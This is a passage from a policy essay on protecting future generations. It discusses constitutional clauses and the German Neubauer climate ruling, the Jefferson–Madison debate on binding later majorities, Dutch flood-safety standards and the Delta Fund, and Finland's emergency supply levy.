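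A narrow mandate would reduce the problem. An institute limited to reporting on threats to human survival would have less room to promote its staff's views on pensions or railways, and outsiders could more easily see when it exceeded its mandate. It would also have fewer natural supporters than a body that dealt with schools and rivers. Finland's committee instead answers to voters, who indirectly choose who controls it and can remove its members at the next election. This answers part of Riedel's objection, but the members still have the usual reasons to favour quick results.

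## Constitutional clauses, courts and the objection that they bind later majorities

Politicians closed Israel's commission by leaving its post empty, and the American technology office by giving it no money. A constitutional clause has no post to fill or budget to cut, so it can go unused for decades and still be available when somebody brings a case. The judges who apply it usually do not answer to the ministers of the day. That independence also leads to the main objection to such clauses, that they can stop a later majority from doing what voters elected it to do.

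### What a clause can require

In *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, Araujo and Koessler (2021) examined every national constitution ever written and found that 81 of the 196 in force in 2021, or 41 per cent, explicitly mentioned future generations. JESC (2025), a Jesuit social centre in Brussels, found such commitments in the constitutions of 15 of the 27 EU member states.

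The weakest kind of clause states an aim, usually in a preamble. The American constitution lists securing liberty "to ourselves and our Posterity" among its purposes, but nobody can win a case on those words alone.

Most of today's clauses place a duty on the state. Since 1994, Article 20a of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, has made it the state's duty to look after the natural conditions that life depends on, in part for the sake of people not yet born. Such a duty does not automatically entitle anyone to sue when the state neglects it.

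A few clauses create a right. Article 112 of Norway's constitution gives every person a right to a healthy environment and says that the use of natural resources should safeguard this right for future generations too. In 2020 Norway's Supreme Court accepted that the article has legal force but set a "very high" threshold for enforcing it, and the environmental groups challenging Arctic oil licences lost.

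It is uncertain how many of the 81 clauses a court could apply, because that depends on judges as well as wording. Certainly few have made a difference in court. Verfassungsblog's *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (2022), a shorter account by the same two researchers, reports that no court had yet enforced an explicit right of future generations. Judges had instead protected the rights of living people in ways that also helped later generations. In a 2020 thesis on the member states of the Council of Europe, Fuente Bravo found many constitutional mentions of future generations but almost no practice. One reason is that the people who could enforce such a clause are not the people it is meant to benefit. Alemanno (2024) likewise concludes in *Protecting Future People's Future* that governments have not kept these promises, and that writing them into law is not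 enough.

The clauses are also limited in subject matter. Araujo and Koessler sort them into four themes: the environment, natural resources, the values of society and public finance. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, has a similar list but puts climate under a separate heading. Neither list has catastrophe as a theme. Anyone who wanted a court to act on engineered viruses would have to stretch an environmental clause, rely on the general right to life or get a new clause passed.

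### How the German court reasoned

The best-known success for a clause of this kind came in Germany. The Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 55 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030 and set yearly limits for each sector until then. It left the limits for later years to a future government regulation. Four groups challenged the Act in the Federal Constitutional Court, and the complainants included German teenagers, residents of German islands and 15 people from Bangladesh and Nepal. The case is named after one of them, the activist Luisa Neubauer.

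The judges' reasoning in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) can be set out in six steps:

1. Article 20a obliges the state to act on climate change until the country is climate-neutral. Parliament had made this duty more precise by adopting the aim of the Paris Agreement, which is to keep warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C.
2. A temperature limit implies a limit on the total amount of carbon dioxide. An official advisory council calculated that Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards. That was its share of a world budget with a 67 per cent chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C.
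3. The Act allowed about 7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2030, of which roughly 88 per cent, or a little over 6 billion tonnes, would be carbon dioxide. About half a billion tonnes would then remain, which is one year's emissions at the decade's average rate.
4. Nobody knows how to remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale, and most activities still release some. As the budget ran out, Article 20a would itself require the state to restrict ordinary life more and more severely. The complainants called this an "emergency stop".
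5. The generous limits before 2030 therefore already threatened the complainants' freedom after 2030. The judges called this an "advance interference-like effect", and allowed the complainants to sue at once because the damage would be irreversible by the time they felt it.
6. An interference with freedom must be proportionate. One generation may not use up most of the budget with little effort and leave drastic cuts to the next. Parliament therefore had to set out the path beyond 2030 in legislation, by 31 December 2022.

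Unusually, the judges treated a permissive law as a restriction on liberty. This let them avoid the question of what rights unborn people have. They held that future generations do not yet have fundamental rights, and that the state owes them only a general duty which no individual can enforce. The successful claimants were living people who expected to be alive in the 2030s. As IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Future Rights of Present Generations* points out, this approach fits constitutions that centre on the individual.

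The argument also failed for the complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal, because German restrictions would never apply to them, however much German emissions might harm them. Two environmental associations that wanted to sue as "advocates of nature" lacked standing, the legal entitlement to bring the case.

The ruling was narrower than many accounts suggest. The judges found that the Act violated neither the right to life nor Article 20a, although International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* describes it as violating both. They left the 2030 target in force because the figure of 6.7 billion tonnes was too uncertain to serve as an exact test. They objected to the lack of an adequate plan for the years after 2030.

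### What parliament did next

Parliament amended the Act on 24 June 2021, a year and a half before the deadline. It added a target of an 88 per cent cut in emissions by 2040 and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. It also raised the 2030 target from 55 to 65 per cent, which the court had not ordered. A federal election was three months away, and politicians who already wanted stronger cuts, including the environment minister, welcomed the momentum from the ruling. Public opinion therefore reinforced the clause's effect, and we don't know how a hostile parliament would have responded.

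Later governments kept the main targets but changed the rules for meeting them. Under the original Act, a ministry whose sector exceeded its yearly limit had to produce a programme of corrections. Under a 2024 amendment, the government can add all the sectors together and must act only if projections show an overshoot two years in a row. Baumann Rechtsanwälte (2026), a law firm acting for one group of complainants, told the Constitutional Court in May 2026 that the amendment had significantly weakened the mechanism. Greenpeace, Germanwatch and 55,000 citizens have brought a separate complaint. In *Constitutional complaint on climate policy* (2025), Climate.Table expected the court to rule on the complaints during 2026.

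Other cases have followed. In January 2026 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the government must set out realistic policies for meeting its climate targets. AFP's *Environmental group challenges Germany's climate plan in court* (2026) reports that the group that won soon sued again, because official data showed that the government's new plan would miss the 2040 target even on optimistic projections. On 30 November the environmental group BUND filed a constitutional complaint against laws that support carbon storage and new gas-fired power plants and that cut emissions targets for heating. Muser Press' *Germany faces court challenge over 'exit' from fossil fuel phase-out* (2026) quotes a government spokesman as saying that ministers remained committed to the targets but also had to consider competitiveness, energy security and affordability.

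So five years after the ruling, campaigners still have to defend it, but the clause gives them a place to do so that does not depend on winning an election.

### When judges decline to act

American campaigners had tried a similar case without such a clause. In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people argued that the federal government had violated their constitutional rights by supporting fossil fuels. A plaintiff in an American federal court has to show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In January 2020 an appeals court accepted that some of the plaintiffs had suffered injuries and that federal policy had plausibly contributed to them. But it held, by two votes to one, that judges could not order the national plan the plaintiffs wanted for phasing out fossil fuel emissions, because judges would then have to design and supervise energy policy for years.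 The case ended in March 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

The German judges avoided this difficulty by telling parliament only to write a plan and leaving nearly all of its content open.

The text of the constitution probably matters too. Montana's constitution requires the state to maintain a "clean and healthful environment" for present and future generations. In *Held v. Montana*, 16 young people used that clause to challenge a law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects. They won at trial in 2023, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2024. They also asked for a simpler remedy than the *Juliana* plaintiffs did, because a judge can strike down a law without having to manage an energy system.

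International law has moved in the same direction, with weaker enforcement. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, gave an advisory opinion on climate change. The judges unanimously agreed that states have duties to protect the climate under treaties and under customary law, which binds even countries that have left the treaties. A state that breaches these duties may have to stop the conduct and pay compensation. The judges used fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting existing duties, but did not create a new duty from it. The opinion is not binding, although national courts can cite it.

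The Declaration on Future Generations, which UN members adopted in September 2024, resembles a constitutional preamble at the global level. Governments promised to take account of people not yet born and agreed to review progress in 2028, but no court can enforce the promise. The Declaration is an annex to the Pact for the Future, which opens with a warning about rising "catastrophic and existential risks". Campaigners can quote these texts and use the 2028 review to ask governments what they have done.

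### Why an extinction risk is harder to bring to court

If some German students sued because parliament had left research on dangerous viruses almost unregulated, the first step of their argument would be well supported. The Constitutional Court has held that the state's duty to protect life extends to future dangers, and that lawmakers on environmental matters must heed even mere indications of serious or irreversible harm if these are reliable enough. But the students would have trouble with nearly every later step of the *Neubauer* argument.

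A court assessing the risk from laboratory experiments would have no equivalent of the carbon budget, which shrinks with every tonne of carbon dioxide emitted. Probabilities would be the obvious substitute, but experts disagree widely about them. Bliss reports that the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, while William MacAskill suggested that it was probably below 1 per cent. Researchers who make such estimates warn that the figures could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

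German judges would not hold parliament to a carbon budget, even though the climate figures were far better than estimates of extinction risk. The world's remaining budget for a 67 per cent chance of staying within 1.5°C was 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2018, but uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions could change that by 400 billion tonnes in either direction. In March 2026 another German court dismissed claims against carmakers because nobody could assign a specific carbon budget to a manufacturer, according to the law firm White & Case. A company whose technology posed an extinction risk could offer the same defence.

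The students' injury would also be hard to describe. The complainants in *Neubauer* expected to live through a period of harsh restrictions. The students could not easily say the same, because extinction would leave nobody to restrict and a virus that never escapes would do no harm. They might argue that lax rules now will force the state to monitor every biologist closely once the techniques have spread. That argument comes closest to the German court's reasoning, but it depends on a guess about what later lawmakers will do, whereas the judges in *Neubauer* could derive the later restrictions from the constitution and the shrinking carbon budget.

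In *Neubauer*, German judges accepted that a burden on virtually the whole population can still affect each complainant individually, so the fact that everyone shares the danger would not bar a complaint there. US federal courts generally reject complaints about harms that everybody shares equally. The Supreme Court has also required threatened injuries to be "certainly impending", a standard that a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster would hardly meet.

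The students could instead invoke the right to life, but German judges apply only a light review to the state's duty to protect it. They intervene only if the state has done nothing, if its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall well short of the goal of protecting life. A government with a laboratory safety law and a pandemic plan would probably meet that standard.

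In 2010 the same court refused to hear a complaint from a woman who feared that experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, would create black holes and destroy the Earth. The judges said that even damage on that scale did not excuse her from explaining how the experiments could cause it. They were right to require this, since otherwise anyone could stop any project by imagining a large enough disaster. However, the requirement also makes it hard to bring a case about a danger that experts take seriously but cannot yet specify.

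The remedy in *Neubauer* would apply to extinction risk better than the reasoning would. A court can check whether parliament has published a plan for the years after 2030 without knowing the exact carbon budget. It could also check whether a government has assessed the risk from engineered viruses, named a responsible minister and set dates for action. A clause on extinction risk would therefore be more useful if it required those steps than if it only declared a right to survive. The Welsh duties show the limit of this approach, since a public body can complete every step and still decide to do little.

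Legal academics are more hopeful about what the law can do. In *Protecting Future Generations* (2021), Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed 516 law professors across the English-speaking world. On average, the professors wanted people living more than a century from now to have over three times the legal protection they believed such people have today. Nearly three-quarters considered legal mechanisms among the most predictable and feasible ways to influence the long-term future, and they rated constitutional and environmental law as especially promising. They also saw a plausible basis for giving future generations standing in at least some cases.

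These results show that the idea is respectable in law schools. They are weak evidence that it would work, because people who have spent their careers on law can be expected to think well of law. Winter also led the Legal Priorities Project, which promotes legal work on the long-term future.

### Jefferson, Madison and later majorities

Thomas Jefferson objected to binding later generations in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He wrote that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but has no right to control it afterwards. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time.

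Jefferson also anticipated the reply that people can always repeal a law they dislike. He thought the power of repeal was no substitute for expiry, because majorities are hard to assemble and organised interests get in the way, so past generations go on governing later ones. Supporters of embedding rely on this same difficulty to keep a programme going through years of inattention.

Madison answered in February 1790 that regular expiry would bring periods of dangerous uncertainty, and that a government so often up for renewal would lose the respect that comes with age. He added that some debts pay for things that benefit later generations, who can fairly help to repay them. He also thought people tacitly consent to a law when they leave it in place.

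Few constitutions have lasted as long as the one Madison defended. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated the life expectancy of constitutions written since 1789 at 19 years, the same figure as Jefferson's. An entrenched clause is therefore a poor way to control the distant future, though it can still outlast several governments.

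Jon Elster once compared constitutions to the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast, as a way for people to protect themselves from their own later weakness. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he conceded that constitution-makers more often bind other people. This weakens the argument from time inconsistency, which justifies a government in binding itself but is much less persuasive when it binds its opponents. Jeremy Waldron objects that when reasonable citizens disagree about rights, a court does not settle the matter by principle alone, because the judges also disagree and take a vote among far fewer people.

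The German judges defended Article 20a on the grounds that elections make democratic politics short-term and that the people whom climate change will affect most have no voice in today's decisions. Almeida Ribeiro, a judge on Portugal's Constitutional Court, proposes that courts treat future generations as an endangered minority. Courts in many countries already examine laws more strictly when a majority burdens people who cannot protect themselves by voting.

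The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because a living minority can tell a court what it wants and complain if its lawyer gets it wrong, whereas a judge has to guess what people in 2200 would choose. The judge can safely assume they would like to exist in a habitable world, but a guess about how much freedom or money present people should give up for a small reduction in risk is much less safe. *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"* argues for replacing talk of future generations' rights with more coherent legal tools.

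A later majority can repeal a bad law, but extinction would leave no later majority. A rule that prevents extinction therefore protects the power of self-government that Jefferson cared about. This is a good reason to accept some constraint, provided the rule actually reduces the risk and leaves people most of their other choices. Without those conditions, a government could defend almost any restriction by saying that human survival depends on it.

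### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021), who research existential risk themselves, warn that officials could misuse the subject to justify emergency powers or dangerous countermeasures. They call the chance that a response does more harm than good "response risk".

Cremer and Kemp mainly criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, in which the worst outcome is the loss of an enormous and technologically advanced future. In the revised version of their chapter, *Democratising Risk* (2024), they cite evidence that few people hold the views behind it. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only some of those would accept the rest of the approach. The researchers who hold such views are concentrated in a few elite universities and the San Francisco area,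 and very rich donors provide much of their funding. Cremer and Kemp think it highly risky to give so small a group "privileged influence over the fate of Homo sapiens".

Under Bostrom's definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology. If a constitution adopted that definition, a technology company could argue that a strict safety law was unconstitutional because it held back progress. A clause limited to human extinction and the collapse of civilization would avoid this problem and come much closer to what most people already want.

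Their criticism applies to persuasion as well. Researchers who advise ministers privately can influence policy without a public vote, whereas a constitutional amendment usually needs a large majority after open debate. The greater danger comes after the amendment passes, when judges must rely on expert witnesses to say what the clause requires. If nearly all the experts come from the same few institutes, the clause gives those institutes power that voters cannot easily take back.

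### Mistakes that are hard to undo

A protected rule may also be wrong. Germany wrote a strict limit on government borrowing into its constitution in 2009, partly to spare later generations the debt. By March 2025 the main parties wanted to borrow heavily for defence and infrastructure, which required amending the constitution by a two-thirds majority. After an election, they recalled the outgoing parliament to pass the amendment because they would have fallen short of two-thirds in the new one. Economists still disagree about whether the limit was a mistake, but it had become an obstacle to spending that was also meant to benefit later generations.

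Facts can change faster than constitutions. BUND told the Constitutional Court in November 2026 that carbon storage was unproven, citing a figure of about 30 commercial projects worldwide. As Muser Press noted, that figure came from a government report of December 2022, and by July 2026, 113 projects were operating. The technology may still be a bad basis for climate policy, but a clause written in 2022 to forbid it or rely on it would have rested on outdated evidence by 2026.

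Rules on existential risk can be deadly if they are too strict or too lax. An entrenched ban on work with dangerous viruses might prevent an accident but also block the development of a vaccine. A permanent right to do such research could be worse. The less experts know about a danger, the stronger the case for rules that can be changed quickly, but the easier it also is for a government under pressure to abandon them.

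### Three ways to loosen the grip

A constitution can fix the aim and leave the means to ordinary politics, which is roughly what the German judges did. Parliament may choose how to cut emissions, and it may even change the climate goal, so long as it does so in a debate the public can follow. It would have to justify a weaker goal, for instance with new research showing that warming is less harmful than scientists feared.

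This meets much of the democratic objection, because later majorities keep most of their choices. But it can fail, as Germany has also shown. The 2024 amendment kept the targets but loosened the procedure for correcting a missed one, so a government can keep the aim while making it less likely to be achieved. Judges can respond by demanding realistic plans, as the Federal Administrative Court did in January 2026, but each such ruling involves them more in choosing the means. With extinction risk, it is also harder to tell whether a policy is meeting its aim, because the absence of a disaster proves very little.

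Review dates deal more directly with mistakes. A true expiry date, such as Jefferson wanted, would give up most of the benefit of embedding, since supporters would need a fresh majority each time. Under a compulsory review, the rule stays in force unless a majority changes it. Fourteen American states automatically ask their voters every 10 to 20 years whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution, and the voters nearly always say no. Regular reviews therefore need not destroy a constitution, though one held just after a scandal or during a recession could still go badly. For extinction risk, it would probably be better to set a fixed date for reviewing the means and a higher threshold for abandoning the aim.

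Citizens' assemblies answer the worry that experts all come from the same few institutes. Cremer and Kemp recommend deliberation by a wider range of people, and an assembly chosen by lot could help write a clause or take part in its reviews. Its members would still be living people deciding for future generations.

France tried something similar. In 2020 a convention of 150 randomly chosen citizens proposed amending the constitution to say that the Republic "guarantees" the preservation of the environment and fights climate change. President Macron promised a referendum, but the two houses of parliament first had to agree on identical wording. The Senate objected to "guarantees" because it might expose the state to too much liability, and the government gave up in July 2021. The dispute was over whether the clause should state an aim or create an enforceable duty, and the citizens had no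 power to settle it.

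## Safety standards and funds that do not depend on each year's budget

A court can order a government to write a plan, as Germany's judges did, but it will rarely decide how much the government must spend on it. A legal duty can therefore exist for years without the money to perform it. If a law requires a health ministry to keep enough antiviral drugs for ten million people, and the finance ministry pays for only enough to treat two million, the health ministry is breaking the law, but the other eight million people still have no drugs. Wales has a small version of this problem. Its Commissioner has a legal power to review public bodies but needs ministers to pay for the reviews.

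Governments have three main ways to close the gap. A dedicated levy is a charge reserved for a single purpose, so it raises money without a yearly decision. A ring-fenced fund protects money already set aside and can often carry over what it does not spend. A numerical safety standard sets the level of protection people must have, so officials have to work out the cost and look for the money. All three can fall short. A levy raises only what its tax base yields, however serious the danger is. Politicians decide how much goes into a fund, and they can relax a standard or fail to meet it.

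The Dutch use all three against floods. Finland pays for its emergency supplies with a levy and a fund.

### The Delta Act, the Fund and the Commissioner

More than half of the Netherlands could flood from the sea, the large lakes or the rivers, and about a quarter is below sea level. In 1953 a storm surge killed more than 1,800 people there, and the country spent the following decades building the dams and barriers known as the Delta Works. Parliament passed the Delta Act, in force since 2012, to keep the work going without waiting for another disaster.

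Under the Act, the government must send parliament a Delta Programme every year, with plans for flood safety, fresh water and building in a changing climate. A Delta Commissioner drafts the programme and reports publicly on whether the funding matches the planned work, but cannot order anyone to spend more. The Delta Fund pays for much of the national government's share of the costs.

The government plans the Fund's budget 14 years ahead, but parliament still adopts it annually, and Staatsblad (2026), the official gazette, contains this year's act. Most of the money comes from the infrastructure ministry's own budget, according to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Jaarverslag van het Deltafonds*, the Fund's annual report. A minister can therefore still cut the Fund. The long horizon helps mainly because the Commissioner and the contractors can see a cut planned for 2033 in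 a published table.

Dutch regional water authorities levy their own taxes, and most of their board members are elected. They pay half the cost of upgrading the main dykes and the ministry pays the other half, according to the Delta Programme's *Delta Plan for Flood Risk Management*. A national government that wanted to stop the upgrades would come into conflict with bodies that have their own income and voters.

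### How a chance of death becomes a dyke

The Delta Programme's *Delta Decision for Flood Risk Management* sets a base level of protection. By 2050 at the latest, nobody living behind the dykes should have a yearly chance of more than 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood. Officials and engineers turn that figure into construction work in five steps, shown here with invented numbers:

1. Officials estimate what a flood would do. In one low-lying district, half the residents could leave in time, and 2 per cent of those who stayed would die. A flood would therefore kill 1 per cent of the residents.
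2. They work back to the flood itself. A resident's yearly chance of death is the chance of a flood multiplied by the share of residents it would kill. To keep the result at 1 in 100,000, the chance of a flood can be at most 1 in 1,000 a year.
3. They consider whether a stricter standard is worthwhile. If a flood would do €20 billion of damage, the expected loss is €20 million a year at odds of 1 in 1,000 and €2 million at 1 in 10,000. A stronger dyke makes economic sense if it costs less than €18 million a year. The chance of a very large number of deaths, or of losing nationally important infrastructure, can also justify a stricter standard.
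4. Engineers design a dyke that meets the standard. They estimate the water levels and waves it must withstand, and the chance that it will fail in other ways, such as water seeping underneath and washing out the sand. They then choose a height, width and materials that keep the combined chance of failure low enough.
5. Water authorities check the existing dykes against their standards. Stretches that fail can join the national Flood Protection Programme, which gives priority to the largest risks.

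The standard depends heavily on the estimate of how many residents could leave in time. If 95 per cent could, a flood would kill only 0.1 per cent of residents, and the standard could loosen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

In January 2026 the infrastructure minister proposed a change of exactly this size for Schiermonnikoog, an island off the north coast. It would make most of the island's planned dyke upgrade unnecessary. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026), a letter to parliament, explains that earlier officials had been too cautious about evacuation, especially on the islands. Northern politicians wanted a separate standard for the islands, but the minister refused, arguing that needlessly strict standards in one place take money from dykes elsewhere that urgently need it.

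The law requires a review of the standards every 12 years, and this review left the great majority unchanged. The water authorities concerned accepted the method, and residents would keep the base level of protection, so the change looks like a genuine correction. But the minister also wrote that rising costs made well-fitted standards more important, and a government short of money will be tempted to revise an assumption. The standards are set by decree, so ministers can change them without a new act.

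### Current spending and the 2050 deadline

All Dutch bodies together spend just over €11 billion a year on flood defences, fresh water and adapting to the climate, or about 1 per cent of national income, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026). The Delta Fund has €1.9 billion for 2026, including €614 million for investment in flood safety and €487 million for operating, maintaining and renewing existing works.

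By January 2026 the Flood Protection Programme had brought 230 kilometres of dyke up to standard in about ten years. The official Delta Programme put the whole task at roughly 1,590 kilometres in its plan for 2026. To finish by 2050, the water authorities and the ministry would need to complete about 57 kilometres a year, two and a half times the average so far. They may speed up, since more than 150 kilometres were already under construction in 2024.

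Progress looks better when measured by the share of people protected. About 80 per cent of those behind the dykes had the base level of protection in 2020, and the programme's forecast for 2030 is 83 per cent. That gain of three percentage points in ten years would still leave 17 to gain in the following twenty.

The programme also faces a funding gap. Its measures from 2015 to 2050 will cost an estimated €38 billion, give or take €4 billion, and the Commissioner expects about €29 billion to be available. A year earlier the estimated gap was €13 billion. It shrank mostly because a new analysis reduced the length of dyke that needs work. *Netherlands needs up to €33 billion to shore up flood defenses* (NL Times, 2023) had reported an estimate of 2,000 kilometres for that length.

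Costs keep rising as well. Over the past year, the estimates for 16 projects close to construction rose by €415 million, about the Flood Protection Programme's annual budget. The government set aside an extra €1 billion for dykes up to 2036, but the Commissioner pointed out that he had already counted this money as available, so the total did not increase.

In answers on the 2026 budget, published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the minister said that dyke upgrades were generally on schedule for 2050. But according to the Commissioner's plan, costs and slow work had made that target harder to meet. In his six-yearly review in September 2026, the Commissioner, Co Verdaas, called continuing on the present course "not an option" and wanted total water spending to at least double, as reported in Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026). The latest programme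 keeps the 2050 goal.

The standards have clearly not guaranteed the money, but they have made the shortage easy to see, because anyone can compare the kilometres finished with the kilometres required. No comparable figure would show that a Welsh health board was spending too little on prevention.

### Finland's emergency reserve

Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency prepares the country for war, blocked trade and other severe disruptions. It stores essential goods and pays for backup systems. The law requires companies in critical industries to keep their own stocks. About 1,500 companies and other organisations belong to the agency's network.

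A charge on energy has long funded the National Emergency Supply Agency. According to the agency's *Finances*, the state collected this "strategic stockpile fee" alongside the excise duties on electricity, petrol, heating fuels and diesel, at about 0.5 per cent of the retail price. The proceeds went into the National Emergency Supply Fund, outside the ordinary state budget. Parliament could have changed the fee at any time but did not have to renew it every year, and few drivers would notice such a small charge on petrol.

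A levy's revenue can fall for reasons unrelated to the danger it is meant to address. Finland's levy was charged mainly on fossil fuels, which Finns are gradually giving up. It once raised €42.5 million a year. In 2024 it raised €38.3 million, according to slides from the National Emergency Supply Agency (2025), even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had given Finland more reason to prepare.

A new law reorganised the system on 1 April 2026. According to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Funding*, the fee now falls mainly on electricity and should raise about €66 million this year, all of it for practical preparations. The agency's running costs, about €25 million a year, have moved into the state budget. This gives parliament more control over the staff and leaves more of the fee for supplies. But a finance minister can now weaken the agency by cutting its staff, even if the Fund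 remains full.

### What happened to the masks

In March 2020 the Finnish government sent face masks and other protective equipment from the reserve to hospitals. The masks were old but usable, and staff could wear them while governments around the world competed for new supplies. Outsiders cannot say how much of the hospitals' need the reserve covered, because its exact contents are secret.

The agency then had to buy more, and it ordered masks and respirators through Finnish middlemen it had not checked properly. According to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG), only a third of the respirators arrived, about 230,000, along with 2 million masks. None of them were good enough for hospitals, though people could use them in less demanding settings. The agency's chief executive left that April.

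A fund outside the budget makes this kind of mistake easier, because officials can pay without first asking parliament. That freedom is also one of the main reasons for having a fund. *NESA goals for the 2023 government programme*, from Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency, argued that the agency needed the money to protect critical infrastructure "quickly, if need be". The rush to buy in a chaotic market probably explains more of Finland's failure than the fund does, since the Netherlands had no such fund and also had to recall hundreds of thousands of faulty masks that March.

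The affair shows that stockpiles are only part of preparedness. The old masks gave Finland some time, but the country then depended on officials who knew how to check a supplier. An agency could practise this between emergencies by placing small test orders and inspecting what arrives.

### The costs of protected money

Reserves tie up money that could do good elsewhere. The Finnish agency had a balance sheet of €2.1 billion in 2024, about 55 times that year's income from the fee. Some of this is useful every day, since the agency also owns shares in companies, but much of a reserve will sit unused in most years. An agency can sell grain before it spoils and replace it, but protective suits may expire in storage. That is a reasonable price for insurance, though voters may notice only the expired suits.

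Protected money can also escape proper checks. The National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025) found that the agency had defined its purpose more broadly than the law did. The auditors questioned whether the Fund should automatically support Virve, the radio network that Finnish authorities use to talk to each other. Virve is worth paying for, but if the Fund pays for it, another part of government can save the money, and the country may end up no better prepared. The auditors also found that nobody tracked what ministries spent on security of supply, so it was impossible to judge whether the funding was sustainable.

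Governments can take money from a fund without abolishing it, and can do so quietly by holding back compensation for inflation. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year and a €600 million budget stays the same, after five years it will buy what €518 million buys today. The Dutch government did not fully compensate the Delta Fund for higher wages and prices in the 2026 budget. In the spring of 2026 it held back price compensation again, according to Rijksfinanciën, the government's budget site. The government also had to bring forward about €225 million from 2027, partly because the Fund had overspent in 2025.

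A government can also move a fund's money between purposes. In *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Kostić over de prioritering*, Karremans (2026) answered an MP who objected that a programme to restore nature in the large lakes and rivers would lose its funding from 2033, while €567 million went to repairing concrete infrastructure. The minister replied that maintenance had needed much more money for years. He may well be right, but the choice shows that a fund protects its total better than it protects any one project.

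A system built after a disaster may also prepare the country better for a repeat of that disaster than for other dangers. Dutch law is most exact about floods, but in the summer of 2026 the country ran short of water, as the Rhine fell to its lowest level in 80 years. The goal for fresh water is only to be "resilient" to shortages by 2050, and the programme's own staff want to make this more concrete. The Fund's 2026 budget provided €8.1 billion for investment in flood safety up to 2039 and €167 million for fresh water. It assigned nothing to fresh water after 2029, though some money not yet allocated could still go to it. The national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer) found in *Zorgen over zoetwater* (2026) that nearly three-quarters of the freshwater measures it studied from 2015 to 2021 had run late.

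The Finnish reserve is a partial answer to this worry. Officials built it mostly for war and blocked trade, but it also helped in a pandemic. Food, fuel and medical equipment are useful in many kinds of crisis, unlike a dyke, which protects only against floods.

### Whether this could work for a danger without precedent

Both systems grew out of experiences that people remembered. The Dutch had the flood of 1953, and Finland, which still relies on shipping through the Baltic, had fought the Soviet Union twice during the Second World War. But memory is not enough. People in New Orleans remembered the flood of 1965, and the city's levees were still unfinished forty years later.

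The benefits are also easy to see. People who pay a Dutch water authority can walk along the dyke that protects them, and Finnish companies in the supply network get help keeping their businesses running. Support crosses party lines in both countries, partly because few people want less flood protection or empty fuel depots. The main disagreements are over who should pay and how much protection is enough.

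These conditions hold only weakly for existential risks. Nobody remembers an extinction, and most of the benefit of preventing one goes to people in other countries. Agreement would also be harder to keep, because the precautions may restrict profitable research. Still, the Dutch example offers some hope. Dutch voters, who remembered the flood of 1953, accepted that some dykes must withstand far worse storms, so rare that none has ever been recorded. Covid-19 might similarly lead voters to accept precautions against engineered pandemics, but advanced AI has had no comparable disaster yet.

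If an event would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying in it is the same as the chance that it happens, so the Dutch base level of 1 in 100,000 a year would allow an extinction risk of about 0.1 per cent per century. Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for existential catastrophe is equivalent to about 1 in 550 a year, roughly 180 times the Dutch limit, although it includes catastrophes that some people would survive. Even 1 per cent per century, which MacAskill thought probably too high, would be ten times the limit. The Dutch set a stricter limit where a flood could kill many people at once.

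A government could not simply write that limit into law, because engineered viruses and advanced AI have no equivalent of the long water-level records and soil tests that Dutch engineers can use for dykes. A minister who wanted to save money could meet the standard by choosing a more optimistic expert. On Schiermonnikoog, other specialists could at least check the new evacuation estimate.

Standards would work better for things that inspectors can measure, such as how many weeks' supply of protective equipment a hospital holds or how often the air filters in a high-security laboratory fail a test. The government would then know what it had to buy, even if nobody could say how much it reduced the risk of extinction.

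A levy does not depend on a probability either. A government could charge laboratories that handle the most dangerous viruses, or companies that train the largest AI models, and use the money for safety inspections. But the inspectorate's income would then rise as the dangerous activity grew and fall if inspectors succeeded in shrinking it. Unlike Finland's agency, which had no say in how much petrol people burned, a safety inspectorate would influence the activity that funded it, so part of its budget would need to come from somewhere else.

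## Requiring officials to analyse rare catastrophes

Dutch engineers estimate how often a dyke will fail, but in most countries no official has to attempt anything similar for engineered viruses or advanced AI. A legislature can change that with a duty to analyse, which obliges a public body to estimate a danger and show how it reached the estimate. Such a duty has four parts:

- A trigger determines when officials must do the work. It can be an event, such as a new bill, or a date.
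- A required estimate tells them what to work out, such as the chance of a disaster, the likely deaths and the cost of prevention.
- Publication lets outsiders check the estimate and use it.
- A consequence gives officials a reason to take the duty seriously. A court might suspend a decision made without the analysis, or a minister might have to answer the findings in parliament.

### Posterity impact statements

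John and MacAskill's posterity impact statements would apply a duty of this kind to new laws. Lord Bird had a similar aim for his British bill. Cargill and John write in their introduction to *The Long View* that he wanted laws "fully and forensically assayed on their long-term future impacts".

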